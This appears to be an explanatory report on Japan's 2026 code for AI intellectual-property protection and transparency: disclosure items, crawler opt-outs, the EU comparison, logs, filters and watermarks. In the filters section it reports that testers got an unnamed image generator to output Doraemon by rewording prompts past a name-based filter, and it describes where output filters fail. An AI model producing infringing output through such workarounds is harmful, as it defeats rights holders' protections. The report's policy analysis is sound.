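> Our contracts contain confidentiality clauses, so we do not disclose this information.

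This does not even confirm that there is a licence for the model, and gives no reason for the clauses.

An adequate one would be:

> We license our base model from one company. Our contract forbids us to name the company, because it gave us terms it does not offer other customers. The choice of model is also central to our product, and competitors could copy the product more easily if they knew which model we use. The licence allows commercial use and further training.

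The start-up keeps the same name secret in both versions. Readers of the second version learn that there is one supplier, what the licence permits and why the company will not disclose more.

The Secretariat published a sample explanation for this item. In the 18 August version of the Cabinet Office's disclosure examples, an imaginary company confirms that it has a licence agreement with a third party but says it cannot name that party, because the contract requires confidentiality and because the matter goes to the core of its business. This explanation is shorter than the adequate version above and gives no reason for the confidentiality duty. Under the rule on contract terms, that duty would be a weak reason by itself, so the explanation depends mainly on the business reason.

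The start-up may face the same problem again if a creator or user asks about a URL under Principle 2 or 3. If it cannot answer, it is supposed to name the company that developed the model. It would have to do so or explain a second time why it will not.

### The promised FAQ

Businesses had complained about the lack of guidance from the beginning. The Japan Association of New Economy told the government in January that it was unclear what an acceptable explanation should contain and how it would be judged. It asked for collections of good examples of both complying and explaining, with allowance for trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. It also feared that people would think a company was acting in bad faith if it chose to explain, and asked how the government would prevent this when the company had a legitimate reason.

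The August text addressed some of these concerns in its sentences on technical impossibility and sensitive information, but it did little about the examples. On 18 August, panel member Okumura, a law professor at Keio University, pointed out that the list of disclosure examples was meant to include sample explanations but contained only one. Okumura wanted several, including some for Principles 2 and 3, and suggested that the Secretariat collect good ones over time in something like an FAQ, choosing them without favouring businesses or rights holders.

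The Secretariat said it would be difficult to add examples immediately but that it would work on them, including through an FAQ. The panel's chair concluded that an FAQ was needed to answer members' questions from that day, including those about cost and competitive advantage. A week later, the government published the disclosure examples with the final code, according to the Current Awareness Portal.

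It is unclear whether the FAQ has been published. Akinai's article of 29 October links to the code, the filing page and the list of companies but does not mention an FAQ, so there may not have been one when filing opened. Without an FAQ, a company that wants to know how the Secretariat views cost or competitive advantage has to read the Japanese-language minutes of the August meeting.

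## What companies are asked to publish about models and training data

Part (1) of Principle 1 covers models, training data and accountability, and part (2) covers measures to protect intellectual property.

The code asks for only an outline of each item and does not define "outline". The drafters refer companies to the Secretariat's disclosure examples for the level of detail. The English version of these examples is the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, subtitled "Specific examples". Most of the sample answers are only a few words long, and the whole answer on web crawling is "Conducted".

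Companies are free to publish more. The drafters expect each company to work out which items apply to it and what information it has on each.

### The model

The Code asks for five items about the model, starting with its name and version. The sample answer is a blank name followed by "Ver2.1". Rights holders need this information to know which model to ask about, because a company may offer several with different training data. It would help more if companies also stated which product runs on which model, but the sample answer doesn't include this.

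The second item is the model's history. The imaginary company gives a release date and the date on which it fixed a function. A release date can show that a work was not in the training data. If a model came out in March and an illustrator first showed a drawing to anyone in June, the drawing was not in the training data for that release. The date cannot show whether the model was trained on works that existed before its release. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, panel member Tamura similarly said in April that if a company can prove it collected nothing after a certain date, this is evidence that its model did not draw on later works.

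The third item, architecture and design, has four sample answers:

- The architecture is "Transformer architecture", the type of neural network behind most large language models.
- The company has signed a licence contract with another, named company to develop the model.
- Users need a graphics processor with a certain amount of memory and a certain version of some software.
- Users can modify and redistribute the model under a free open-source licence.

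Only the contract is likely to help a rights holder, because if an image app runs on another company's model, that other company probably has most of the training records. However, in the Secretariat's one sample explanation, the fictional company withholds the name of its model supplier.

The fourth item is the terms of use. The sample answer prohibits any use that breaks a law or regulation and links to the full terms. A rights holder can't learn much about training from this item, but can cite the terms when complaining to the company about a user.

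The longest sample answer describes a training process that almost any chatbot goes through. The model first learns to predict the next word from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The company then adjusts it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for the kinds of answers people prefer. A rights holder would learn more from a statement that the company had trained the model further on particular artists' work, because the copyright exception may not cover such training. One respondent wanted companies whose models specialise in a particular style to disclose whether they had the rights holders' permission, according to the Cabinet Office's digest of the consultation, but the drafters did not add this to the code.

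The final text of this item mentions only the training method. The December 2025 draft also covered parameter settings, which it said included the model's reasoning process and the grounds for its decisions. Some respondents feared that readers would take this as a demand for full technical details.

### The training data

The sample answers about data are much shorter:

- **Types of data:** text, images, audio and video
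- **Web crawl:** conducted
- **Private datasets:** obtained through a licence agreement
- **Public datasets:** uses a named structured dataset
- **Data from other sources:** obtained from a named data provider
- **Synthetic data:** used, to strengthen safety

(The English version has "enhanced security" in the last answer, but the Japanese word means safety.)

No item calls for a list of websites or works, or even for the amount of data.

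The name of a public dataset is probably the most useful of these answers. Outsiders can often download such a dataset and search it, and some image datasets consist largely of web addresses and captions. A match gives the illustrator a good reason to ask whether the company used the picture, but it does not prove that it did, since the company may have filtered the dataset first. The data provider's name is useful too, because the illustrator can ask the provider where it got its material.

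The answer on private datasets is much less informative. A novelist learns that somebody licensed data to the company, but not whether it was the novelist's own publisher. If another model generated the synthetic data, that model may have learned from the novelist's books, but it isn't identified in the sample answer.

The drafters added one type of data to this part of the list, data for retrieval-augmented generation. The newspaper association had asked for this at the April hearing, for cases where a company stores the material that its system looks up. Disclosure about training alone would miss much of what worries news organisations, because a model that finished training last year can still summarise this morning's article if it can look it up. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 23 April, the commercial broadcasters told the panel that many people read the AI's answer and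 never visit the source site, which damages a business that depends on advertising.

The addition gives newspapers less than it seems to, because a company only has to outline the *types* of data. It could write "text" or "news articles" without naming a newspaper. In the Japanese disclosure examples of 18 August, the Secretariat added retrieval to the description of the item but left the sample answer as text, images, audio and video. The English version doesn't mention retrieval, and its introduction still invites businesses to use the examples when commenting in the public consultation, which closed in January.

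### Crawlers

Companies should give more specific information about their crawlers. In the sample answer, the imaginary company lists two of its own crawlers and two that belong to other companies. For each crawler, it gives a name and the date continuous data collection began. The only purpose it states is collecting data to improve the model.

Crawler names are the most useful item for anyone who runs a website, because they can search their server logs for them. The newspaper association told the panel that some AI companies do not disclose their crawlers' names and that some get their data through other businesses. It said that without the names, newspapers have trouble gathering evidence and setting up robots.txt. The names of crawlers run by those other businesses therefore matter as much as the names of an AI company's own.

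A crawler's name in the log proves that it visited the page, but not that the developer trained a model on that page. "Improve the model" could also mean either training or testing. The dates in the sample answer show when collection began, but not when the company took its last copy for a particular version.

One respondent objected to publishing even the names of crawlers, which it considered too sensitive. Another wanted the item deleted, arguing that it would restrict the freedom to analyse data under Article 30-4. On 21 April, panel member Ueno asked why this was a problem, since operators of search crawlers often publish the names already, so websites can see what those crawlers take. The Business Software Alliance declined to give a definite answer, saying it was still checking with its members what they could disclose.

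The businesses' objection is not very convincing. Website operators can already see crawler visits in their logs. Publication would let them learn which company sent the crawler, which they need to know to ask it to take a licence or tell it not to crawl their sites.

### Accountability

The last item concerns decisions that people make while developing, providing or using the system. A company outlines how far others can trace these decisions, to the extent that tracing them is technically possible and reasonable. The imaginary company answers in five parts:

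- It continuously records logs of its model evaluations and keeps them for the period in its own rules.
- Its chief AI officer is responsible for the work of a named team.
- It divides responsibility among rights holders, users and others by contract.
- It responds to stakeholders according to its own rules.
- It documents its work according to its own rules.

Companies can keep the rules themselves private. A rights holder learns which position is responsible, though not necessarily who holds it, and that some records exist. Knowing that the records exist could help in a lawsuit, because a company that has publicly described its logs would find it hard to deny having them. But evaluation logs record how a model performed in tests, and a rights holder is more likely to need records of where the data came from.

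The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted the code to specify how and how often companies record their training data, and how long they keep the records. Some businesses objected that approval documents and minutes of customer meetings are nearly always trade secrets, and that making every decision traceable is unrealistic. The drafters left the item almost unchanged. The sample answer contains no internal documents, so the businesses were mostly objecting to something that companies don't have to publish.

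### A disclosure that would be enough

The answers below are for Tanuki Draw, an image generator from an imaginary company. They are about as detailed as the Secretariat's, and sometimes more detailed.

| Item | What the company publishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Tanuki Draw 3.0 | Whether version 2 used the same data |
| History | Released on 1 April 2026; drawing of hands improved on 10 June 2026 | When data collection for version 3.0 ended, and whether the June update used new pictures |
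| Architecture and licences | Diffusion model; licence contract with Company N; needs a 16 GB graphics processor | What Company N trained its own model on |
| Terms of use | No illegal use (link to full terms) | What happens to users who break the terms |
| Training process | The model learns to remove noise from captioned pictures; the company then adjusts it using people's ratings | Whether the company gave it extra training on particular artists |
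| Types of data | Images and text | How many pictures, and how many of them are drawings |
| Web crawl | Conducted | Which websites |
| Private datasets | Obtained through licence agreements | Who licensed them, and whether the artists agreed |
| Public datasets | Uses SketchSet | Which pictures the company removed before training |
| Other sources | Obtained from data provider P | Where P got the pictures |
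| Synthetic data | Used to strengthen safety | Which model generated it |
| Crawlers | TanukiBot since 1 February 2025 and P's crawler PBot since 1 May 2025, to improve the model | Which pages they copied, and which of those the company used |
| Accountability | The chief AI officer is responsible; the company keeps evaluation logs and documents its work under its own rules | What the rules require, and whether the company kept records of its data sources |

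An illustrator with her own website could look for TanukiBot and PBot in her logs, search SketchSet for her pictures, and write to Company N and provider P. If she finds PBot in the logs, she has grounds for suspicion but no proof. If she only posts on a social media platform, she has no logs to check, and she can't tell from "Web crawl: Conducted" whether the company crawled that platform.

### Is the architecture a secret?

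The item about architecture isn't useful enough to creators to justify how much it annoyed businesses. The Japan Internet Providers Association (2026) argued in its consultation response that an AI company's choice of architecture is itself intellectual property and central to its competitive advantage. It said even an outline could help competitors imitate a model or work out how it was built, and asked the drafters to remove the item or make it much more abstract.

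The association also worried that if providers disclose whose models they use, rival developers would get a list of customers to approach. It said this already happens with business software and IT infrastructure.

American trade groups made similar arguments. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, said that even high-level descriptions of a model's architecture and data sources could reveal proprietary systems or business strategy. In January, the Business Software Alliance added that attackers who know how a company trained a model to detect malware can change their methods to avoid detection. It wanted the code to ask only for general, non-confidential information, and opposed lists of training URLs.

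ABEJA, speaking for 11 AI start-ups at the April hearing, made a better case against the item. It asked how many members of the public know the difference between a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network for processing sequences such as text. It also asked what knowing which one a company uses could tell anyone about intellectual property, a question the start-ups had tried and failed to answer. ABEJA raised confidentiality only as its third objection.

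The arguments about secrecy and uselessness are hard to reconcile when applied to the sample answer, "Transformer architecture." That answer is useless to an illustrator mainly because so many models have this architecture, so it would not help a competitor much either. The secrecy argument is strong only when a company describes how its design differs from others. One respondent in the consultation therefore proposed that a broad label such as "Transformer-based" or "diffusion model" should be enough. The drafters did not put this into the code, but the sample answer has the same effect.

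On 21 April, panel member Okumura asked the Japan Intellectual Property Association whether the sample answers revealed trade secrets, or whether only more detailed answers would. The association replied that architecture and design specifications would often be trade secrets, which companies could not disclose, and doubted how much such specifications would help rights holders. It did not identify anything in the sample answer that would harm a company. Another respondent in the consultation said that businesses could provide many of the items in as much detail as the examples.

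The concern about suppliers' names is more realistic, because a competitor's sales team would want them. Creators also need the names, and the drafters kept the item. A provider can still follow the sample explanation and withhold the name.

### Calls for more detail

Rights holders mostly approved of the list but thought the answers lacked detail. The newspaper association said the proposed level of detail was not excessive, and that companies could explain an omission if disclosure would cause real harm. Some respondents complained that the phrase "matters related to" data was too vague and that the examples would not let anyone identify the datasets. The second complaint is only partly true, because the sample answers include space for the names of a public dataset and a data provider, but not for the name of a private dataset or its owner.

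The record industry's international federation, IFPI, made the most detailed proposal. It wanted companies to publish:

- information describing each piece of training content;
- the URL it came from, unless the company had used everything on that domain;
- the date and time at which the company obtained it;
- who was responsible.

The drafters did not ask companies to publish this information. It would have let a record company check for its own songs without asking anybody, but companies would have had to publish a very large catalogue, possibly with billions of entries, and give competitors the full list of sources that developers consider most sensitive.

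Other respondents wanted a comparable, machine-readable format, which would have been much cheaper and revealed no extra secrets. If every company reported its crawlers in the same format, a programmer could build a tool to check a server log against all of them at once. Without a shared format, somebody has to read each company's page and copy out the names. The final text says only that the information is expected to become standardised as companies gain experience. Developers of open-source models disliked even that, fearing that the examples would become a fixed checklist that did not suit the many ways they distribute their work.

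Some respondents asked whether a large company with many models could describe only its main services, because a complete account would be very long and difficult to maintain. The Japan Intellectual Property Association wanted companies to be allowed to report by business unit or by AI system. The final code has no rule on either point, so readers should check which products a disclosure covers before relying on it.

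In August, the drafters added a sentence against hasty criticism in response to businesses' fear for their reputations. It calls for orderly dialogue and applies only to immediate criticism based solely on missing items.

This gives companies only limited protection. Critics have not signed up to the code, and the sentence does not ask them to stay silent about a false answer, a poor explanation or a disclosure that leaves out nearly everything. It is reasonable to ask an illustrator to read a company's explanation before condemning the company on social media.

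### The European Union's public summary

The nearest European equivalent to this part of the code is a legal duty under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act. A company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, using a template that the European Commission published in July 2025.

The biggest difference concerns crawled websites, for which a company in Japan need only write "Conducted". The European template requires the company to name its crawlers, give their purposes and collection periods, and list the top 10 per cent of all the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The company also gives the size of its training data in broad ranges.

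The European summary lists domains but not individual pages or works. An illustrator could learn that a developer crawled a large art platform but not whether it copied her drawings, and her own small website would probably fall outside the top 10 per cent. The Japanese sample answer, however, doesn't identify any of the sites a developer crawled.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce it, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began, so some older models may not have one yet.

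At the April hearing, Yosuke Okada asked four organisations whether they found the Japanese draft stricter or more lenient than the EU law. The newspaper association thought a simple comparison was impossible because the EU law is binding and the Japanese code is not. The anti-piracy body, CODA, said countries naturally use different methods. The Japan Intellectual Property Association and the Business Software Alliance considered the Japanese draft stricter in some respects. They pointed out that it covered many more companies and required disclosure to the public, whereas in Europe the information went to regulators and businesses that build on a model.

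They are right about architecture, because European developers must give technical documentation to regulators on request, and separate information to the companies that use their models, but do not have to publish either. The comparison is misleading for training content, because the European summary is public. The Japanese code covers more companies and more technical items, but the European law requires more disclosure about crawled data and is enforceable with fines.

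ABEJA complained that a company active in both Japan and Europe would have to do the disclosure work twice. CCIA wanted Japan to recognise disclosures that companies make under other international frameworks. The code does not formally provide for this, but a developer with a European summary has already done much of the work on training data, and the code does not prevent it from linking to that summary in its Japanese disclosure. Japanese creators can also read the European summaries.

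### Why the drafters removed the reference to the EU law

The purpose clause of the earlier drafts referred to the AI Act, which encouraged people to judge the code by how closely it matched the Act. Some respondents praised its consistency with European rules, and one called it a hybrid of European and American governance. Others complained that it was stricter than the Act.

The lawyer Nakasaki (2026) describes the EU as setting rules for AI and copyright in advance, and the United States as relying mainly on courts to decide afterwards. Japan's code fits neither description because it sets expectations in advance but has no penalties.

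ABEJA told the panel that the claimed match with Europe was wrong, because Principle 1 had only a rough European counterpart and Principles 2 and 3 had none. It also denied that European law represented an international consensus, saying that South Korea was about the only other country to have adopted a similar statute. It preferred the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies already answer questions about copyright and other topics.

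The Secretariat said the reference could mislead readers of a non-binding code, which is a sensible reason for the change. A company reading the old clause might have thought that following the Japanese code would satisfy European law, or that the government was using a voluntary document to introduce European-style regulation.

The list in part (1) is nearly the same as when the clause cited the AI Act, except that the drafters cut the parameter settings and added retrieval. This hardly supports Yosuke Okada's reading, recorded in the Cabinet Office's minutes of 18 August, that deleting the citation meant Japan was moving away from the European model. In the same revision, the drafters added that companies should carry out Principle 1 "for the time being" and that they expected further work on training-data transparency to take account of international alignment.

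## What companies are asked to do to prevent misuse of intellectual property

Part (2) of Principle 1 lists nine measures to protect intellectual property, and a company discloses the status of its response to each. Taken literally, this is only a duty to report. A company could write that it does not use watermarks without explaining why, because Principle 1 calls for reasons only where a company can't disclose something. The drafters evidently hoped companies would carry out the measures, since they worded every measure as an action. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 23 April, ABEJA took the list to mean that companies should carry out the measures and also publish what they have done. It said the European code of practice has companies take similar steps without publishing them.

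The sample answers below are those of the imaginary company in the Cabinet Office's disclosure examples, slightly shortened.

| Stage | Measure | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Adopt principles for protecting intellectual property, make clear who is responsible, review them at least once a year and publish a summary | Principles adopted (link); a department follows them, reviews them yearly and publishes the results |
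| Collection | Do not infringe others' intellectual property when using data, including in development and training | A process checks development and training; the terms of use have a clause against infringement |
| Collection | Work on using crawlers that obey access restrictions such as paywalls and machine-readable instructions such as robots.txt; publish this for each user agent and give notice of changes | Complies with paywalls; uses crawlers that follow robots.txt; publishes the policy (link) |
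| Collection | Keep training logs for a certain period | Keeps logs for the duration of use |
| Collection | Work to avoid crawling pirate sites | Reviews information from public bodies and excludes sites; exchanges information with rights holders' organisations |
| Output | Take technical measures against infringing output, as far as possible | Has a filter |
| Output | Use watermarks, C2PA or other technical proof of origin, as far as possible | Complies with C2PA; uses digital watermarks |
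| Output | Tell users not to use output they think infringes | Has a clause in the terms of use |
| Redress | Set up a suitable contact point, make the requirements for complaints as clear as possible and keep records of responses | Has a copyright contact point (link); keeps records |

### Policy and the duty not to infringe

The governance measure is mostly paperwork. A company writes a policy, puts a department in charge of it and reviews it at least once a year. The final text keeps that minimum without the qualifier "as a rule". The Japan Intellectual Property Association asked how detailed the published summary should be, but the final text doesn't specify. Creators can learn little about any particular model from a policy, but customers and journalists can quote it if the company breaks it.

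The duty not to infringe adds nothing to existing law. The association still wanted to soften it, because companies often can't tell whether a particular use infringes. It proposed asking companies to take measures "as far as possible" and treating a company's response as adequate if the company can show that its training falls within Article 30-4. The drafters adopted neither proposal.

The measure protects the rights of "others" (他者), but in the Cabinet Office's Japanese sample answer, the fictional company checks only that it isn't infringing the rights of "other companies" (他社). This is probably a typing error, since both words are pronounced *tasha*. A company that copied the answer word for word would not be committing to check for infringement of the rights of individuals, such as freelance illustrators.

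The anti-piracy body CODA disagrees with foreign developers over which training infringes. It told the panel that they read Article 30-4 too broadly, and asked the government to explain to them that training partly for the purpose of enjoyment is illegal. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 21 April, panel member Ueno replied that the official guidance interprets Japanese law, which may not govern training that a foreign company does abroad. The newspaper association said that some developers it had spoken to had never heard of the guidance, and others were unsure whether Japanese law applied to them. The duty not to infringe doesn't settle the disagreement, because a company that trains its models in California can say that it infringes nobody's rights there.

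The record industry wanted the code to go beyond intellectual property in the narrow sense and protect rights in a person's likeness, a celebrity's right to control the commercial use of their name and image, and interests under the Civil Code and unfair competition law. These rights matter to record companies because a singer whose voice a model imitates may have no copyright claim. The drafters did not add these protections to the nine measures.

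### Paywalls and robots.txt

Under the Japanese text, AI businesses should use crawlers that obey the paywalls and robots.txt files of the websites they visit. The Cabinet Office's English version mistranslates this as "implement measures such as access restrictions via paywalls", which sounds as if businesses should put up their own paywalls. The English disclosure examples describe the measure correctly.

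A paywall can keep out a crawler that has no account if the server withholds the article until the reader logs in. But some publishers send the whole article to the browser and cover it with a subscription notice, and a crawler that ignores the notice can copy the text underneath. Even a strict paywall does not stop a crawler that logs in with a subscriber's account.

With robots.txt, a website only makes a request. The file sits at a fixed address on the site and contains groups of rules. Each group applies to certain crawlers, which the website picks out by name, as the internet standards body IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) describes. A website that wanted to refuse TanukiBot, the imaginary crawler from the previous section, would write:

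```
User-agent: TanukiBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for every page on the site. If TanukiBot complies, it first downloads the file, finds the group with its name and doesn't crawl the site. Other crawlers ignore this group because it doesn't name them.

This is why the drafters want companies to publish their policy for each user agent. A company may run one crawler for training, another for its search index and a third that fetches a page when a user asks about it, and a website's owner may want to refuse only the first. The drafters also want companies to give notice of changes, because if the company renames TanukiBot, the rule above stops working, and the website's owner won't know until somebody notices a new name in the server logs. The drafters didn't specify how a company should give notice. One respondent to the consultation also wanted companies to publish the history of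 their crawling policies, so that people could see which policy applied when a crawler took a particular page, but the drafters left this out.

robots.txt has several weaknesses:

- The developer can ignore it, or send a crawler under a false name.
- The file only affects future visits. A website that refuses a crawler today cannot get back what the crawler copied last year.
- It only covers one site. If someone has reposted a drawing elsewhere, a crawler can take it from there.
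- Only the site's operator can edit it. An illustrator who posts on a social media platform depends on the platform's choice.

The newspaper association told the panel that its members use robots.txt to block crawlers, and that it had confirmed cases of AI companies ignoring the file. It also reported disguised crawlers. It gave no figures and did not say which companies were responsible, and some of its members are suing an AI company, so its account is evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is. The association said it hoped the code would improve the situation, and it supported the crawler measure as drafted.

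The commercial broadcasters wanted more. They asked that companies not use a website for training or retrieval without permission if the rights holder has objected. This would cover objections that a crawler can't act on as it can on robots.txt, such as a notice in a website's terms of service that forbids AI training. The book and magazine publishers went furthest, asking developers to train on content only under licence. They argued that a model can absorb a vast number of works and produce so much from them that people stop using the originals, which would leave nobody to pay for new ones. The drafters adopted neither request.

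The crawler measure already goes further than copyright law in one respect, because a company that obeys robots.txt gives websites an opt-out that Article 30-4 doesn't. The newspaper association thinks a service that evades robots.txt may infringe copyright, but it mentioned no court decision that supports this. Yosuke Okada of ABEJA was still uneasy about the measure in August. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Okada pointed out that the robots.txt discussion came from the EU AI Act, which the drafters no longer cited. This is a fair point about where the drafters got the idea, although websites were using robots.txt decades before the Act.

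### What counts as machine-readable

Panel member Tamura raised two better-founded problems with the wording in April.

The first objection was that the measure is too broad. It covers machine-readable instructions "such as" robots.txt, so a company might have to obey any format that anybody invents. Tamura suggested limiting it to standardised formats, but the drafters didn't. In *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*, Vaughan (2026) writes that people rarely define "machine readable" precisely enough to act on. The paper was written for the Common Crawl Foundation, which publishes a huge archive of web pages. Vaughan separates five properties: whether a program can find an instruction, parse it, interpret it, act on it and verify it. A program may be able to parse a sentence such as "please don't train on my work" at the bottom of a page but not act on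 it, because the sentence doesn't specify which pages or uses it covers.

Tamura's other concern was crawlers that collect pages for both search and AI training. A newspaper that refuses such a crawler disappears from the search results, so it has to allow AI training on its pages to keep its readers. Tamura wanted the code to include this problem, but the drafters did not add it. Several large companies began to address it in the autumn.

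### One refusal for all companies

On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced a setting called "Disallow AI Training" for all its customers, including those on free plans. *Refuse AI Training, Keep Search Crawling* (Okada, 2026) explains that a website operator who turns it on lets Cloudflare add a refusal of AI training to the site's robots.txt. A crawler that collects pages for both search and AI training, if it supports the setting, still visits the site for search, but its owner does not use the pages for training.

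Apple and Google supported the setting at launch, and Microsoft planned to do so by early 2027. Until then, a site that wants to keep its pages out of Microsoft's training has to take another step, such as adding a "NOARCHIVE" tag to each page. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon have separate crawlers for search and training, so Cloudflare can block the training crawlers.

Six weeks later, on 30 October, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each announced support for a signal that any website can use, whether or not it is a Cloudflare customer. ITmedia NEWS's *Refusing AI Training in One Step Through robots.txt* (2026) explains how it works. A website puts a shared label where the name of a crawler would normally go:

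```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

With this, a website asks all participating companies not to train on anything on it except its press kit. "Allow" gives permission, and a website that doesn't use the label has expressed no preference. The file's grammar stays the same, so older programs that read robots.txt still work. The IETF's 2025 draft had instead added a new kind of rule, "Content-Usage", to the file.

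The companies are moving at different speeds:

- OpenAI aims to support the signal within a few months of the announcement.
- Microsoft will start reading it on 1 February 2027. It will also let websites set a preference for a single page, which will override the one in robots.txt.
- Google aims for 2027, and will apply the refusal to its existing opt-out control too, unless the website has set that control separately.
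- Anthropic has started work, according to Kevin Kelly, the employee who wrote the proposal, but needs time to extend it to all its services.

The main benefit of the shared signal is that websites don't need to know every crawler's name. Three lines cover every company that honours the signal, including future ones. Currently, a newspaper has to find out what each company calls its training crawler, write a rule for it and watch for new ones.

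The signal doesn't stop anyone from copying the page. It is separate from the ordinary rules on crawling, so a crawler may still take the page for search, and the company must then leave it out of its training data. Outsiders can't see whether it has. The definition of training is also narrow, covering only the use of content to change a generative model's parameters. Looking up an article to answer a question changes no parameters, so the signal doesn't cover the use that newspapers and broadcasters complained about most. Microsoft will offer separate controls for that use. The proposal also lets companies give priority to their own controls or to individual contracts, and it has no formal standing at the IETF, where Kelly submitted it as an individual.

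The signal also does not solve the older problems of copies on other sites and data that companies have already collected. In September 2024, the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the development of internet standards, held a workshop on the shortcomings of robots.txt and similar ways of opting out. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) came out only in May 2026, which suggests how slowly formal standards develop in this field.

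At the April hearing, the Business Software Alliance cited the IETF's work as a reason for Japan not to rush into rules that might conflict with it. This measure conflicts little with that work, because the phrase "machine-readable instructions such as robots.txt" is loose enough to include the shared signal. The looseness that worried Tamura has turned out to be useful. However, the measure covers only what crawlers obey, and a crawler can copy a page carrying the signal without disobeying it. A company that accepts the code should therefore say whether it keeps such pages out of its training data, not just that its crawlers follow robots.txt.

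### Pirate sites

To avoid pirate sites, a developer typically keeps a list of their domains and either tells the crawler to skip them or deletes their pages before training. The list is always out of date, because operators move to new addresses when the old ones are blocked. It also misses pirated copies on legitimate sites. The commercial broadcasters published a survey in March 2026 and told the panel that large amounts of infringing material are on major platforms, social media and many other websites, as well as on dedicated pirate sites. No developer will list a major video platform as a pirate site, so a developer would have to identify individual infringing uploads there.

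Rights holders and businesses came close to agreeing on who should write the list. The Japan Intellectual Property Association, whose members include both, wanted public bodies to compile the website addresses and send them to AI companies. In the sample answer, the imaginary company similarly acts when a public body gives it information, and it exchanges information with rights holders' organisations. This approach is sensible because a small developer can't investigate thousands of foreign websites, but it also lets a company wait, since it has nothing to review unless a public body sends it a list.

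The record industry's federation, IFPI, wanted the code to state outright that crawling pirate sites is not allowed. The publishers wanted severe penalties for AI content based on illegally uploaded data. In the final text, companies only have to "work to avoid" crawling such sites. The wording also leaves out a common way of getting pirated works, downloading a collection that somebody else has already made, because that isn't crawling. The duty not to infringe could still apply.

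### Training logs

The log measure is one short sentence in the code and does not specify what a log should contain or how long a company should keep it. A footnote refers to the government's *AI Guidelines for Business*, in which two ministries recommend logging the development and training process within reasonable limits, given the amount and content of the data. They suggest that companies choose the retention period partly by how important the logs would be as evidence in a claim for damages. One respondent to the consultation similarly wanted the period to depend on risk instead of being the same for everyone.

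The sample answer "Keep logs for the duration of use" is unclear. If it means as long as people use the model, a company could delete the logs on the day it withdraws the model, even if an illustrator is still preparing a lawsuit over pictures made with it.

ABEJA explained to the panel why many companies have few records of the pages they crawled. To crawl a newspaper's site, a company gives the crawler the home page's address, and the crawler follows the links from there and downloads whatever it finds. The company therefore has a list of home pages but not of articles. ABEJA said that, as far as it knew, ordinary crawlers don't automatically record each address. When Ueno asked whether a company could reconstruct the addresses for past crawls, ABEJA said it could not, because the logs don't exist.

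ABEJA said a company could write a new program to record addresses in future crawls, but storing them would take up a lot of expensive server space. The company would also have to record which pages it deleted, because a developer may throw away half of what it downloads, such as pages that turn out not to be articles. ABEJA knew of no system that does all this and thought one might be too slow to run.

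This argument is convincing for past crawls by small companies, but too pessimistic about future ones. Common Crawl stores the address of each of its billions of pages along with the content, so developers who start from its archive get both. Tracking deletions takes more work, but a developer can do it by keeping the address with each document while cleaning the data. The measure gives companies a reason to set this up before the next crawl, which is much easier than reconstructing the information later.

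### Filters

A company can try to stop infringing output at several points. It can check the user's request against a list of names and refuse requests for, say, the manga character Doraemon. It can add hidden instructions to every conversation telling the model not to reproduce protected works. It can also check the output before the user sees it. For text, a program looks for long runs of words that match a known work. For pictures, a second model converts the output into a list of numbers and measures how close it is to the lists for known images. The Business Software Alliance told the panel that many AI models already have such filters or hidden instructions, and that the government would do better to encourage them than to have companies answer questions about training data.

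CODA, which has negotiated with OpenAI over the video generator Sora 2, described how such a system can fail. When it tested an earlier generative AI system, which it did not name, typing "Doraemon" did not produce the character, but different wording produced as many Doraemons as the testers liked. CODA added that the results varied a great deal over time. It did not report how many prompts it tried or how often they succeeded, so the test shows that users could get around the protection but not how easily.

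The result is what you would expect if the system was checking for names. Tamura told the panel that any single picture contributes very little to a model, but that a model trained on many pictures labelled "Doraemon" learns the character from all of them together. A description of the character can then be enough to bring it out. Checks on the output catch some of these cases, but they have gaps of their own:

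- A program that looks for matching words misses a close paraphrase or a translation, even if it keeps enough of the original's creative expression to infringe.
- A program that compares pictures only recognises works in its reference collection, which will have Doraemon in it but probably not the work of a little-known illustrator.
- A strict filter also blocks lawful pictures, including those of a publisher drawing its own character, because the program doesn't know who has a licence.

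Filters also let through imitations of an artist's style. Many artists object to these most, but copyright doesn't protect style alone, so a company that allows them hasn't failed at this measure.

The panel's chair asked the Business Software Alliance whether relying on output alone would require filters so strict that users could hardly get any output. The alliance listed possible factors for judging infringement, such as the degree of similarity and the user's intentions, but didn't really answer the question.

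ABEJA objected to asking developers for safeguards at all. It argued that most infringement happens when a user asks for an existing character, and that nobody expects the maker of a photocopier to install safeguards against copying. The publishers argued that a developer whose system infringes has assisted in the infringement and should be liable along with the user. The comparison with a photocopier is weak because a photocopier can't copy a drawing until someone puts it on the glass. A user can get Doraemon out of an image generator without having a picture of Doraemon, because the developer has already trained the model on many of them. This is a good reason to expect some precautions from developers, although it doesn't follow that they should be liable for everything a determined user produces.

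IFPI wanted a duty to use effective measures, and the broadcasters wanted companies to describe their measures publicly. One respondent asked the drafters to delete "as far as possible", but they kept it. In the sample answer, the company states only that it has a filter, which is nearly useless to a rights holder. A company could safely disclose what the filter checks (requests, output or both), which kinds of work it covers and how the company tests it.

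### Watermarks and provenance records

A digital watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In a picture, the generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a detector that knows the pattern can find it. In text, the generator uses a secret key to slightly favour certain words when several would fit, and the detector checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance.

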